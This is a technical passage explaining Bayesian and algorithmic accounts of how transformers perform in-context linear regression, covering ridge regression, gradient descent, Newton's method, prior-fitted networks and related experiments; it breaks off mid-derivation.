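# Bayesian and algorithmic accounts of in-context regression in transformers

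## The regression task and the estimators a transformer might match

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to predict from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. It became widely known through large language models. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a translation prompt that pairs "maison" with "house" and "chat" with "cat", then ends with "chien", and the model supplies "dog". Because the weights don't change, any learning happens in the single pass of computation that turns the input into an output.

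That pass is hard to study in language, because nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text or write down the best possible answer to a prompt. Linear regression removes both obstacles. The task is to find the weights that turn a list of input numbers into an output number, and statisticians have long known which predictions are best and how to compute them. Since 2022, researchers have therefore trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on long streams of small regression problems and compared their predictions with those of textbook methods.

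On the Bayesian account, the transformer averages over the tasks it might be facing, weighting each by its probability given the examples. On the algorithmic accounts, it runs a recognisable procedure, such as gradient descent or Newton's method, from layer to layer. Whether these accounts conflict depends on what each one describes, which a few short calculations make much clearer.

### The network

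A transformer works on a sequence of vectors called tokens. In a language model, a token represents a word or part of a word, but here it holds numbers from a regression problem. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each token separately. The layer adds the output of each step to the token's existing vector.

For attention, the layer multiplies every token $e_i$ by learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update token $j$ it takes the inner product of $q_j$ with each key, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weighted sum of the values then passes through another learned matrix, $P$:

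$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i(k_i^\top q_j)\, v_i$$

A layer usually runs several such "heads" in parallel, each with its own matrices. Most models in this literature also have a causal mask, which limits the sum to tokens at or before position $j$, so no prediction can use later examples.

Much of the theory concerns a simpler version. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, omit the softmax, which leaves linear self-attention:

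$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_j$$

The bracket is now a sum with one term per context token and does not involve the query. This makes the layer easy to analyse. With the right matrices, which a later section gives, the layer performs a step of gradient descent.

### The task

A task is one weight vector $w$ with $d$ entries. To build a training sequence, the researcher draws $w$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ in each coordinate, draws inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ from a standard Gaussian, and computes

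$$y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Every pair in the sequence shares the same $w$, and the next sequence gets another. The transformer receives $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, and has to predict each $y$ from everything before it. One sequence thus poses a whole series of regression problems: the first prediction has no examples behind it, the second has one, and so on. Training lowers the squared error averaged over all these positions.

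The papers set up this task differently. Garg and colleagues used $d = 20$ and no noise. Their model followed GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and they trained it for 500,000 steps with 64 new prompts per step. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used $d = 8$, up to 16 examples, a noise variance of 0.25 and a prior variance of 1. They also drew $M$ weight vectors once, at the start, and trained only on those. Von Oswald and colleagues put $x$ and $y$ together in a single token and scored only the last prediction. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, mostly used no noise, and in some experiments used inputs that varied much more in some directions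 than in others.

Gradient descent refers to two separate processes in this literature. Researchers use it, or a relative of it, to train the transformer, changing the network's weights over hundreds of thousands of steps. In the algorithmic account, a second gradient descent would run inside the trained network, within one forward pass, and update an estimate of $w$ held in the activations.

### Why squared error points to the posterior mean

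Take one context $C$ of example pairs and a query $x$, and let $f$ be the model's prediction. The examples rarely settle what $w$ is, so from the model's position $y$ is still random. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2 \mid C, x\big] = \big(f - \mathbb{E}[y \mid C, x]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid C, x)$$

The cross term vanishes because $y$ minus its own conditional mean averages to zero. The variance does not depend on $f$, so the best prediction is the conditional mean of $y$. This holds for every context separately and therefore for the training loss. Since fresh noise also averages to zero, the best prediction equals $\mathbb{E}[w \mid C]^\top x$, where $\mathbb{E}[w \mid C]$ is the mean of $w$ over all tasks, each weighted by its probability given the context, and $x$ is the query. Raventós and colleagues derive the result this way, as do Akyürek,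 Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*.

Even this predictor makes errors. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives the exact error for uncorrelated inputs with unit variance. Apart from the noise on the query's own output, the error is the trace of the posterior covariance, which is the uncertainty about $w$ that remains after seeing the examples, summed over directions.

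The derivation finds the predictor that minimizes the loss for a stated distribution of tasks. It does not establish whether a given network can represent that predictor or whether training reaches it. The posterior predictive is a distribution over the next output, but minimizing squared error requires only its mean. A network could therefore predict that mean exactly without representing how uncertain it should be.

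With a Gaussian prior the posterior mean has a closed form. Stack the example inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a vector $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(w \mid C) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\|y - Xw\|^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\tau^2}\Big).$$

The exponent is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is itself Gaussian and its mean sits at its peak. Finding the peak means minimising $\|y - Xw\|^2 + (\sigma^2/\tau^2)\|w\|^2$, which is ridge regression: least squares with a penalty on large weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

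$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = \Big(X^\top X + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} I\Big)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

In this setting, the ridge penalty is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so the task distribution determines it, whereas in everyday statistics the analyst tunes it.

If the prior contains only $M$ training tasks $w^{(1)}, \dots, w^{(M)}$, all equally likely, the same argument gives a weighted average of those $M$ vectors:

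$$\hat w_{\text{dMMSE}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{\|y - Xw^{(i)}\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. It is a memorizing predictor because it can only combine tasks from the training list, and before the first example it returns their average. Ridge regression is the generalizing predictor. Both are Bayes-optimal, dMMSE for a prior over the training list and ridge regression for the Gaussian the list was drawn from.

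### Estimators that come from procedures

The other candidates start from a recipe and have no prior in their definition. Ordinary least squares picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the context. With fewer examples than dimensions many weight vectors fit perfectly, and it then takes the shortest one:

$$\hat w_{\text{OLS}} = (X^\top X)^{+} X^\top y,$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudo-inverse, a stand-in for the inverse when the matrix has none. As the noise goes to zero, ridge regression turns into this estimator, as Akyürek and colleagues point out. In the noiseless experiments, then, "Bayes-optimal" and "least squares" name the same predictions.

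Gradient descent starts from $\hat w_0 = 0$ and repeatedly moves the estimate in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest, with a step size $\eta$:

$$\hat w_{t+1} = \hat w_t + \eta\, X^\top (y - X\hat w_t)$$

Iterative Newton's method goes after the inverse matrix instead. Write $S = X^\top X$ and let $A_k$ be the current guess at its inverse. Then

$$A_0 = \alpha S, \qquad A_{k+1} = 2A_k - A_k S A_k, \qquad \hat w_k = A_k X^\top y.$$

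For a single number $s$ with guess $a$, the Newton update squares the error $1 - sa$, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. Gradient descent and Newton's method both converge to the least-squares solution, but Newton's method is much faster. According to Fu and colleagues, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$ steps for gradient descent and $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$ for Newton's method, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$.

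### Two tasks, one example

The two Bayesian estimators differ even in one dimension. Suppose the training list holds only two tasks, $w = 1$ and $w = -1$, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context is a single example with $x = 1$ and $y = 0.5$.

Under $w = 1$ the output differs from its expected value by 0.5, which gives a likelihood proportional to $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.607. Under $w = -1$ it differs by 1.5, which gives $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011. The task $w = 1$ therefore gets 98.2% of the weight, and the dMMSE estimate is $0.982 - 0.018$, about 0.96. Ridge regression with a Gaussian prior that has the same mean and variance as the list, 0 and 1, has a penalty of 0.25 and gives an estimate of $0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4$.

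If the output doubles to $y = 1$, the ridge estimate also doubles, to 0.8. The dMMSE estimate rises only slightly, to about 0.999, and cannot exceed 1. At $y = 4$, ridge would give 3.2 while dMMSE would still give 1. In this example the dMMSE formula reduces to the S-shaped curve $\tanh(4y)$, whereas ridge is the straight line $0.8y$. The same contrast holds in any dimension. For given inputs, ridge regression, least squares, gradient descent from zero and Newton's method all multiply $X^\top y$ by a matrix computed from $X$, so they are linear in $y$, while the memorizing predictor, dMMSE, is not. An experimenter can therefore look for dMMSE by rescaling the outputs, without examining the network's internals.

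Averaged over the noise at $x = 1$, the expected squared error in $w$ on the two listed tasks is about 0.07 for dMMSE and 0.20 for ridge. If the tasks come from the Gaussian instead, the error for dMMSE rises to about 0.43, while ridge stays at 0.20. Ridge has the same error in both cases because its average error depends only on the prior's mean and variance, which the two priors share. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) use this fact in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Neither estimator is better in general, so a claim that a model is "Bayes-optimal" needs to specify the distribution of tasks.

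### Different procedures, nearly the same answers

The differences among the linear estimators are subtler and are clearest along the eigenvectors of $S = X^\top X$. A large eigenvalue $s$ means that the example inputs vary a lot along its eigenvector, so the data determine that component of $w$ well. The least-squares estimate of the component has noise variance $\sigma^2/s$. Each of the other estimators keeps some fraction of this estimate, called the estimator's shrinkage factor.

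For ridge with penalty 0.25 the factor is $s/(s + 0.25)$. In gradient descent every step multiplies the remaining distance to the least-squares solution by $1 - \eta s$, so after $t$ steps of size 0.1 the factor is $1 - (1 - 0.1s)^t$. For Newton's method started at $S/100$, the squaring rule gives $1 - (1 - s^2/100)^{2^k}$ after $k$ iterations. (Fu and colleagues print a starting scale that would be $2/100$ when the largest eigenvalue is 10. That sits exactly on the edge of convergence: the error in the top direction starts at $-1$, squares to 1 and stays there. Half the scale avoids the problem.)

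| Estimator | s = 10 | s = 1 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.25 | 0.976 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Gradient descent, 10 steps | 1 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Gradient descent, 15 steps | 1 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Newton, 7 iterations | 1 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Newton, 8 iterations | 1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

If a context has only the eigenvalues 10 and 1, fifteen steps of gradient descent nearly match ridge regression. When the least-squares solution and the query both have a component of 1 in each direction, ridge predicts 1.776 and gradient descent 1.794. The noise on a single output has a standard deviation of 0.5, nearly thirty times that difference. Newton's method passes ridge on its way to least squares, but in this example it happens to do so between two iterations. Its component in the direction with eigenvalue 1 goes from 0.72 to 0.92, while ridge gives 0.8.

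The differences between these estimators have little effect on the loss. In the direction with $s = 1$, the expected squared error is 0.200 for both ridge and fifteen gradient steps, to three decimals. It is 0.207 for seven Newton iterations, 0.219 for eight, and 0.25 for plain least squares. The error is flat near its minimum, so an estimator's shrinkage can be off by a tenth with very little increase in error. Because training optimizes only the loss, it does little to determine which of these procedures a network ends up with, at least as long as the contexts look like this one.

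Gradient descent and ridge regression are also close beyond this example. Ali and colleagues studied gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps, where the factor becomes $1 - e^{-ts}$ (they divide $S$ by the number of examples, which only rescales $s$). No ridge penalty gives the same factor for every $s$. But they proved that, for a prior that treats all directions alike, gradient descent with the best stopping time has an average error at most 1.22 times that of ridge with the best penalty.

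Ridge does not always outperform gradient descent. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, compared the two on individual problems, each with its own fixed $w$. They found that suitably stopped gradient descent is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor, but on some problems ridge is worse by a gap that grows as a power of the sample size, even with its best penalty. This is consistent with the optimality of ridge, which holds on average over tasks drawn from an isotropic Gaussian and not for every single $w$, such as one that lies along the directions where the inputs vary most.

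### What is computed, and how

The terms used to sort out this dispute come from the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels for understanding a device that processes information. From top to bottom, they are what it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and its physical machinery. His example is a cash register, which adds because the rules that define addition are the ones shoppers expect a bill to follow (the order of the goods should not change the total, and a returned item should cancel out). Whether it works in base ten or binary is a question about representation and algorithm. Marr's *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) makes the same point with the Fourier transform, which a digital computer and an arrangement of lasers and photographic plates compute by different algorithms.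 He described the levels as "coupled, but only loosely".

"Ridge regression with penalty 0.25" belongs to the top level because it names a function from contexts to predictions, which many procedures can compute. One procedure inverts the matrix directly. Another adds the examples one at a time and updates the inverse after each, which Akyürek and colleagues proved a transformer can do. A third runs gradient descent on the penalised loss until it converges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes ridge as the posterior mean and gradient descent as a way of approximating it with finite computation. The claims that a transformer outputs the posterior mean and that it runs gradient descent on a penalised loss can therefore both be true of the same network.

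The Bayesian description is still useful when the match is imperfect. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, argue that the ideal solution helps us understand a system that only roughly approximates it, because the places where the system falls short are clues to its algorithm. For example, if a network kept 0.65 of the least-squares solution at $s = 1$, where ridge keeps 0.80, it would match the Bayesian solution poorly, and ten steps of gradient descent would be a rather good candidate for its algorithm.

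The accounts conflict when they imply different outputs. With the two-task list, no amount of gradient descent from zero on the context's squared error can give 0.96 at $y = 0.5$ and 0.999 at $y = 1$, because its answers are linear in $y$. A network that produced those numbers would be using another method. Bayesian accounts can also conflict over which prior the predictions reflect. The "non-Bayesian" in Raventós and colleagues' title refers to a departure from the posterior mean for the $M$ training tasks. The same predictions can be close to Bayes-optimal for the Gaussian from which those tasks were drawn.

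Gradient descent and Newton's method reach the same final answer if run long enough, so comparing final predictions cannot distinguish them, and the evidence has to come from the intermediate estimates. Akyürek and colleagues make a similar distinction. They treat agreement between predictions as a finding at Marr's computational level, and examine quantities inside the network for evidence at the algorithmic level.

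A stronger Bayesian claim, that the network actually represents a prior and updates it as examples arrive, also belongs on that lower level. It competes directly with the algorithmic accounts, and matching outputs are weak evidence for it. Ali and colleagues proved that every iterate of gradient descent, given a small enough step, exactly solves a penalised least-squares problem whose penalty depends on $X$. In the example above, fifteen steps amount to a penalty of about 0.26 along $s = 1$ and none along $s = 10$, whereas ridge has a penalty of 0.25 along both. A quadratic penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, so gradient descent always computes the posterior mean for some prior, provided that the prior may change with the inputs. The claim that the network is Bayesian therefore rules something out only if its proponents fix the prior before they see the context.

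Marr suggested telling apart algorithms that compute the same thing by pushing them to their limits, where they tend to fail in very different ways. He gave up his own first algorithm for matching the images of the two eyes because of evidence from human perception, but kept the theory of what such matching computes. In regression, the column for $s = 0.1$ is a mild test of this kind, with ridge at 0.29 and Newton's method at 0.01. A harsher test is to multiply every input by about 1.6, which raises the eigenvalue of 10 to 25. Ridge regression then keeps 0.99 of the least-squares solution in that direction. Gradient descent with the step size still at 0.1 overshoots further at every step, and after fifteen steps its estimate is more than 400 times too large.

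## The Bayesian account: training on many tasks yields the posterior prediction

For a given distribution of tasks, no predictor has a lower expected squared error than the posterior mean. Proponents of the Bayesian account argue that training on many tasks pushes a network towards the Bayes-optimal predictor, which minimizes the loss. On this view, the network's apparent in-context learning is just this predictor's response to more data. The argument applies to any network that reads a sequence and to any family of tasks, and it is older than the regression experiments.

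### Training data filtered by Bayes' rule

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument for the case where a task is drawn from a prior and a sequence of observations is then drawn from that task. The network predicts each observation from the ones before it. Its loss, which does not include the task, is the negative log probability it assigned to the observation that followed.

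Suppose each training sequence records tosses of a single coin, whose chance of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Some coins produce the opening heads, heads, tails more often than others, so among the sequences that open this way, each kind of coin appears in proportion to its posterior probability. The next toss therefore lands heads in 3/5 of these sequences, which is the posterior predictive probability (for this prior, the number of heads plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two). To minimise its loss, the network has to predict 3/5, even though nobody has computed a posterior. Ortega and colleagues call such data "Bayes-filtered". They describe the inference as amortised because the averaging over tasks happens during training, and afterwards a prediction takes only a forward pass.

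Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, applied the idea to transformers that read example pairs. Let $p$ be the posterior predictive for a context $C$ and query $x$, and let $q$ be the distribution that the network predicts. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y \mid x, C)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{C,x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{C,x}\big[H(p)\big]$$

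The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$ and is zero only when the two agree. The second is the entropy of $p$, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The network cannot change this entropy, so it can lower the loss only by bringing $q$ closer to the posterior predictive. This result is stronger than the one for squared error, which determines only the mean of the prediction, because the network must also match the uncertainty.

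Müller and colleagues call a transformer trained this way a prior-fitted network. They first tried it on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions with an exact formula for the posterior. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with more training datasets. They then put a prior on the smoothness and scale of the functions, which leaves no exact formula. Approximations can still be compared by their loss, because the identity above implies that a lower loss means a smaller divergence from the unknown posterior predictive. The network had a lower loss than two standard methods. It was more than 200 times faster than the one that picks a single best setting of the smoothness and scale, and at least 1,000 times faster than the one that samples many settings.

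### Concepts in documents

Language models train on ordinary text, not on lists of example pairs. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that documents serve as the tasks. Each document has a hidden "concept" that determines its structure. A short biography, for example, often goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from earlier ones. A prompt that pairs Einstein with "German" and Gandhi with "Indian" gives evidence for the same concept, so the model can then supply Marie Curie's nationality.

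Such a prompt is an unusual document, however, because it jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can still work despite these jumps. They modelled each concept as a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which each state emits a token. After $n$ examples, the likelihood of a rival concept relative to the true one is $\exp(n\, r_n)$, where $r_n$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If the evidence each example gives about the concept outweighs the distortion from the jumps, $r_n$ converges to a negative value and the relative likelihood of the rival concepts shrinks exponentially with $n$. With enough examples, the prediction is then as accurate as it would be if the concept were given.

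A test of this theory used small transformers and LSTMs trained on 1,000 documents generated from five concepts. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It did not rise when the training data contained only one concept, or when the prompt used a concept from outside the training family. Both failures fit the theory, since in the first case training does not require the model to infer a concept, and in the second the right concept has zero prior probability.

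Another result is harder to reconcile with the theory. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a 12-layer transformer, a 16-layer transformer and an LSTM reached nearly equal losses on held-out documents (1.42, 1.43 and 1.44), but their accuracies on prompts were 84.6%, 88.7% and 95.8%. The LSTM was the most accurate despite having the highest loss. The theory assumes that a model fits the training distribution exactly, in which case the models would not differ in this way. If the fit is only approximate, two models can predict documents equally well and still treat prompts differently, because prompts hardly resemble anything in the training data.

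### What has to hold

The optimality argument is a theorem about the minimum of a loss, and four conditions have to hold before it describes a real network.

The network must be able to represent the posterior predictive, or something close to it. Akyürek and colleagues' one-layer transformers, for example, did not come close to matching it. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) found that the posterior predictive also gets harder to match as the number of dimensions grows or as the prior mixes more components.

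Training must use enough sampled sequences for their average loss to approximate the expected loss. The prior is the distribution from which the researchers sampled training tasks, even if it covers only a finite list.

Training must get close to the minimum, which the theorem does not guarantee. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, summarize these first three conditions as "sufficient capacity, infinite data, and perfect optimization", and add that every real transformer falls short of them.

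Finally, training must cover the test inputs. The loss is an average over training contexts, so if one kind of context makes up a millionth of the data, an extra unit of loss there raises the average by only a millionth of a unit. Errors on contexts that never occur in training don't affect the loss. Ortega and colleagues warn that on unfamiliar inputs, especially sequences longer than those in training, accuracy depends on how the network happens to generalise.

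### Regression with and without noise

Linear regression allows an exact check of how closely real transformers meet these conditions. Garg and colleagues measured error on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 20 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, least squares recovers the weights and has no error. The transformer's error was 0.02, and it fell to 0.0006 with 40 examples.

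The paper also tests whether the network could have done this by recalling tasks from training. Training included 32 million weight vectors, but picking the best of them for each new problem would still leave an error of about 0.2. With fewer than 20 examples, the data don't determine the weights, so the paper measures how the prediction changes as the query moves. The change follows the part of $w$ in the span of the example inputs, which is the minimum-norm least-squares solution.

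These results fit the Bayesian account and the hypothesis that the transformer does least squares equally well, because the two make the same predictions on noiseless data. Akyürek and colleagues distinguished the two accounts by adding noise. For example, if the noise variance in the earlier example rises from 0.25 to 1, the Bayes-optimal shrinkage factor at eigenvalue 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.5, while the least-squares factor stays at 1.

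The experiment used eight-dimensional problems and transformers large enough that capacity was unlikely to matter (the best configuration had 16 layers). Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior variance $\tau^2$. For each combination, they computed the mean squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of ridge regression with various penalties. They averaged over contexts with fewer than eight examples, which are too few to determine the weights, so the penalty has a large effect. The penalty that best matched the transformer rose with the noise and was the Bayes-optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, for every combination.

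This is the best behavioural evidence for the Bayesian account in regression, because the theory predicts how the network should change when its training data change. The evidence rules out any fixed rule, such as plain least squares or ridge with a constant penalty, but not a procedure with settings that training tunes to the noise, such as gradient descent with early stopping.

*Universal priors* (2026) reports a similar match in a different problem, estimating many unknown quantities whose common prior is uncertain. The paper selects cases in which even the exact Bayesian estimator makes sizeable errors, and the transformer's distance from that estimator was small compared with those errors.

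### Elimination and hidden states

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) extends the comparison to discrete problems. It uses tasks with a known posterior and far too many possible hypotheses for a network to memorise. Its main measure is the gap, in bits, between the entropy of the network's prediction and that of the exact posterior predictive.

In the first task, elimination, each sequence uses a new one-to-one mapping of 20 symbols onto themselves and reveals it one pair at a time. Every output that has not yet appeared is equally likely to come next, so the entropy of the correct prediction falls from 4.3 bits at the start to 1 bit when two outputs remain. A transformer with 2.67 million parameters was off by 0.003 bits on average. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain feed-forward network, with the same number of parameters received the whole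 context as one long input and was off by 1.85 bits.

In the second task, the network has to track a hidden state. Each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states, and a header gives the model's probabilities. The exact solution updates a probability for each state after every symbol. On sequences of the length used in training, the transformer's average error was 0.000075 bits and the MLP's was 0.41 bits.

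The numbers are impressive, but they need some context:

- There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible mappings in the elimination task, yet the correct prediction for a new symbol depends only on which outputs have already appeared. A network that keeps a list of used outputs would match the posterior without representing a single mapping. An LSTM also did well on this task, with an error of 0.009 bits, so the MLP's failure says little about transformers in particular.
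- The figure of 0.000075 bits comes from a transformer that the authors optimised for the task. Another one of about the same size, which they used to compare architectures, had an error of 0.049 bits, some 650 times larger.
- On sequences two and a half times the training length, the error rose to 0.029 bits. Agarwal and colleagues take the smoothness of the rise as evidence for a general recursive procedure. It is still nearly 400 times the error at the trained length.
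- Two different distributions can have the same entropy. The authors therefore also computed the KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive, which was about 0.0008 nats for new symbols in the elimination task and 0.0001 nats in the hidden-state task. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

They also tested linear regression, with three dimensions, six examples and outputs sorted into 41 bins. The transformer's divergence was 0.034 nats, against 0.22 for the MLP. The transformer did clearly better, but its divergence was about 300 times that in the hidden-state task, so "exact" is too strong a word for regression.

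A follow-up, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026), reports a case where training falls well short of a known optimum. Each sequence shows a function on 16 symbols that is, with equal odds, either a rotation (add a constant and wrap around) or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. After three pairs that fit a rotation, the posterior probability of a rotation is already 0.995. A transformer's entropy error was 0.12 bits when the symbols were ordinary integers. Shuffling the symbols' meanings for every sequence, with their order given in a header, raised the error to 1.28 bits.

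The correct posterior is the same in both versions, because the header contains everything needed to undo the shuffle. Yet networks up to 112 times larger also failed. The transformers coped with shuffled symbols when the functions had a pattern they could detect without arithmetic, so shuffling alone was not the obstacle. They failed to learn to decode the header and do modular arithmetic with the result. Training can therefore fail to find a low-loss solution even when one exists and is easy to write down.

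### Prior-fitted networks in practice

If the Bayesian account is right, one can build a useful predictor by writing a program that generates plausible datasets and training a transformer on its output. TabPFN, a series of prior-fitted networks for tabular data, uses this method. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version that was trained only on synthetic data and handles tables with up to a million training rows. On TabArena, a standard benchmark for tabular data, a single forward pass of the network outperforms all other models, including ones tuned and combined for each dataset. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) followed in September, by which time Google had a rival, TabFM. Researchers have used earlier versions for drug discovery and stroke diagnosis, among many other applications listed in *TabPFN-2.5* (2025).

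The results vary by dataset. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compared TabPFN-3 on eight medical datasets with XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used methods that combine many decision trees. TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 on a diabetes dataset, against 0.828 for the better of the two. It scored lower on two large collections of intensive-care records, with 0.792 against 0.819 and 0.759 against 0.792.

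This is good evidence that training on samples from a prior produces strong predictors for real problems. It is weaker evidence that their predictions equal the posterior predictive, because nobody can compute the exact posterior for TabPFN's elaborate prior. Real tables also don't come from that prior, so a predictor that is Bayes-optimal for the synthetic data could still be less accurate than decision trees on hospital records.

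In the same comparison, running TabPFN-3 with half of its 24 layers changed none of the eight scores by more than 0.003. The network apparently doesn't need every layer to make its predictions.

### Why agreement says little about the procedure

The main objection to the behavioural evidence follows from the optimality argument itself. Let $f$ be the network's prediction and $f^*$ the posterior mean. The decomposition of squared error in the previous section implies that, on average over the training distribution,

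$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(f^* - y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f - f^*)^2\big].$$

The left side is how far the network's loss is above the minimum, and the right side is its distance from the Bayes-optimal predictor. Because the two are equal, any network with a low enough loss will agree with the posterior mean on data like its training data, whatever it does internally. When researchers report this agreement for a well-trained transformer, they are reporting that training went well. On contexts like the earlier one with eigenvalues 10 and 1, a network that ran fifteen steps of gradient descent would also appear Bayesian by this test.

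Dalal and colleagues found that training sometimes fails, so each success still shows that a transformer can closely represent the Bayes-optimal predictor and that ordinary training can find it. This supports the Bayesian account as a description of what the network computes, and several of its proponents claim no more than that. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusion concerns the function from inputs to outputs, and Ortega and colleagues write that trained networks behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

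Matching predictions can't show what a network represents about the task either. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and a single observation, $x = (1, 1)$ and $y = 1$. A Gaussian prior and a prior that favours weights near zero both give a posterior mean of $(0.5, 0.5)$. The best answer under squared error for the query $(1, -1)$ is therefore 0 in both cases, although the predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the other.

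Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tried to overcome this limit by examining memory as well as predictions. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with known optimal solutions, and the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the optimum. For a coin, a Bayesian predictor needs to remember only the numbers of heads and tails. They trained one small network to map such summaries to the LSTM's memory states, and another to map in the opposite direction. For trained LSTMs, the mapped states largely led to the right outputs.

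This is some evidence that the memory holds the quantities a Bayesian would track. But the memory states of untrained LSTMs were often about as easy to translate. The authors suspect that even a random recurrent network retains enough of its past inputs for a translator to recover the counts.

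## The gradient descent account: each attention layer takes a learning step

We can't infer what procedure a network runs just from the fact that its predictions match the posterior mean. Proponents of the gradient descent account write down weights that make an attention layer perform a step of gradient descent, then check whether training produces the same weights. Von Oswald and colleagues found the simplest such weights. They hypothesize that a transformer builds a loss from the examples in its context and lowers it by gradient steps during the forward pass. The evidence is very good for a single linear attention layer but weaker for models that are deeper and more like ordinary transformers.

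### Changing the targets instead of the weights

Take $n$ example pairs and a current estimate $\hat w$. The loss in this construction is the squared error averaged over the context,

$$L(\hat w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat w^\top x_i - y_i\big)^2,$$

and a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the estimate by

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(\hat w^\top x_i - y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

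(The earlier formula for gradient descent had no $1/n$, which only rescales $\eta$.)

A transformer has no obvious place to store $\hat w$, and its own weights are fixed during the forward pass. The loss after the step, however, can be rearranged:

$$L(\hat w + \Delta w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(\hat w^\top x_i - \big(y_i - \Delta w^\top x_i\big)\Big)^2$$

Subtracting $\Delta w^\top x_i$ from each target therefore has the same effect on the loss as adding $\Delta w$ to the estimate. An attention layer can do this subtraction because the targets are entries in the tokens. If the estimate starts at zero, the new targets are the residuals, the part of each output that has not yet been fitted. The next layer can then treat the residuals as a new regression problem and start from zero again.

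### The matrices

Each context token holds an input and its output, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. The query token holds the query input and the negative of the initial prediction, $(x, -\hat w_0^\top x)$, which is $(x, 0)$ when $\hat w_0 = 0$. Von Oswald and colleagues choose

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ \hat w_0^\top & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \frac{\eta}{n}\,I.$$

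Multiplying these with the tokens gives the keys $k_i = (x_i, 0)$, the queries $q_j = (x_j, 0)$ and the values $v_i = (0,\ \hat w_0^\top x_i - y_i)$. The values are thus the current errors, and the product of a key and a query is the inner product of two inputs. Linear self-attention then adds to token $j$

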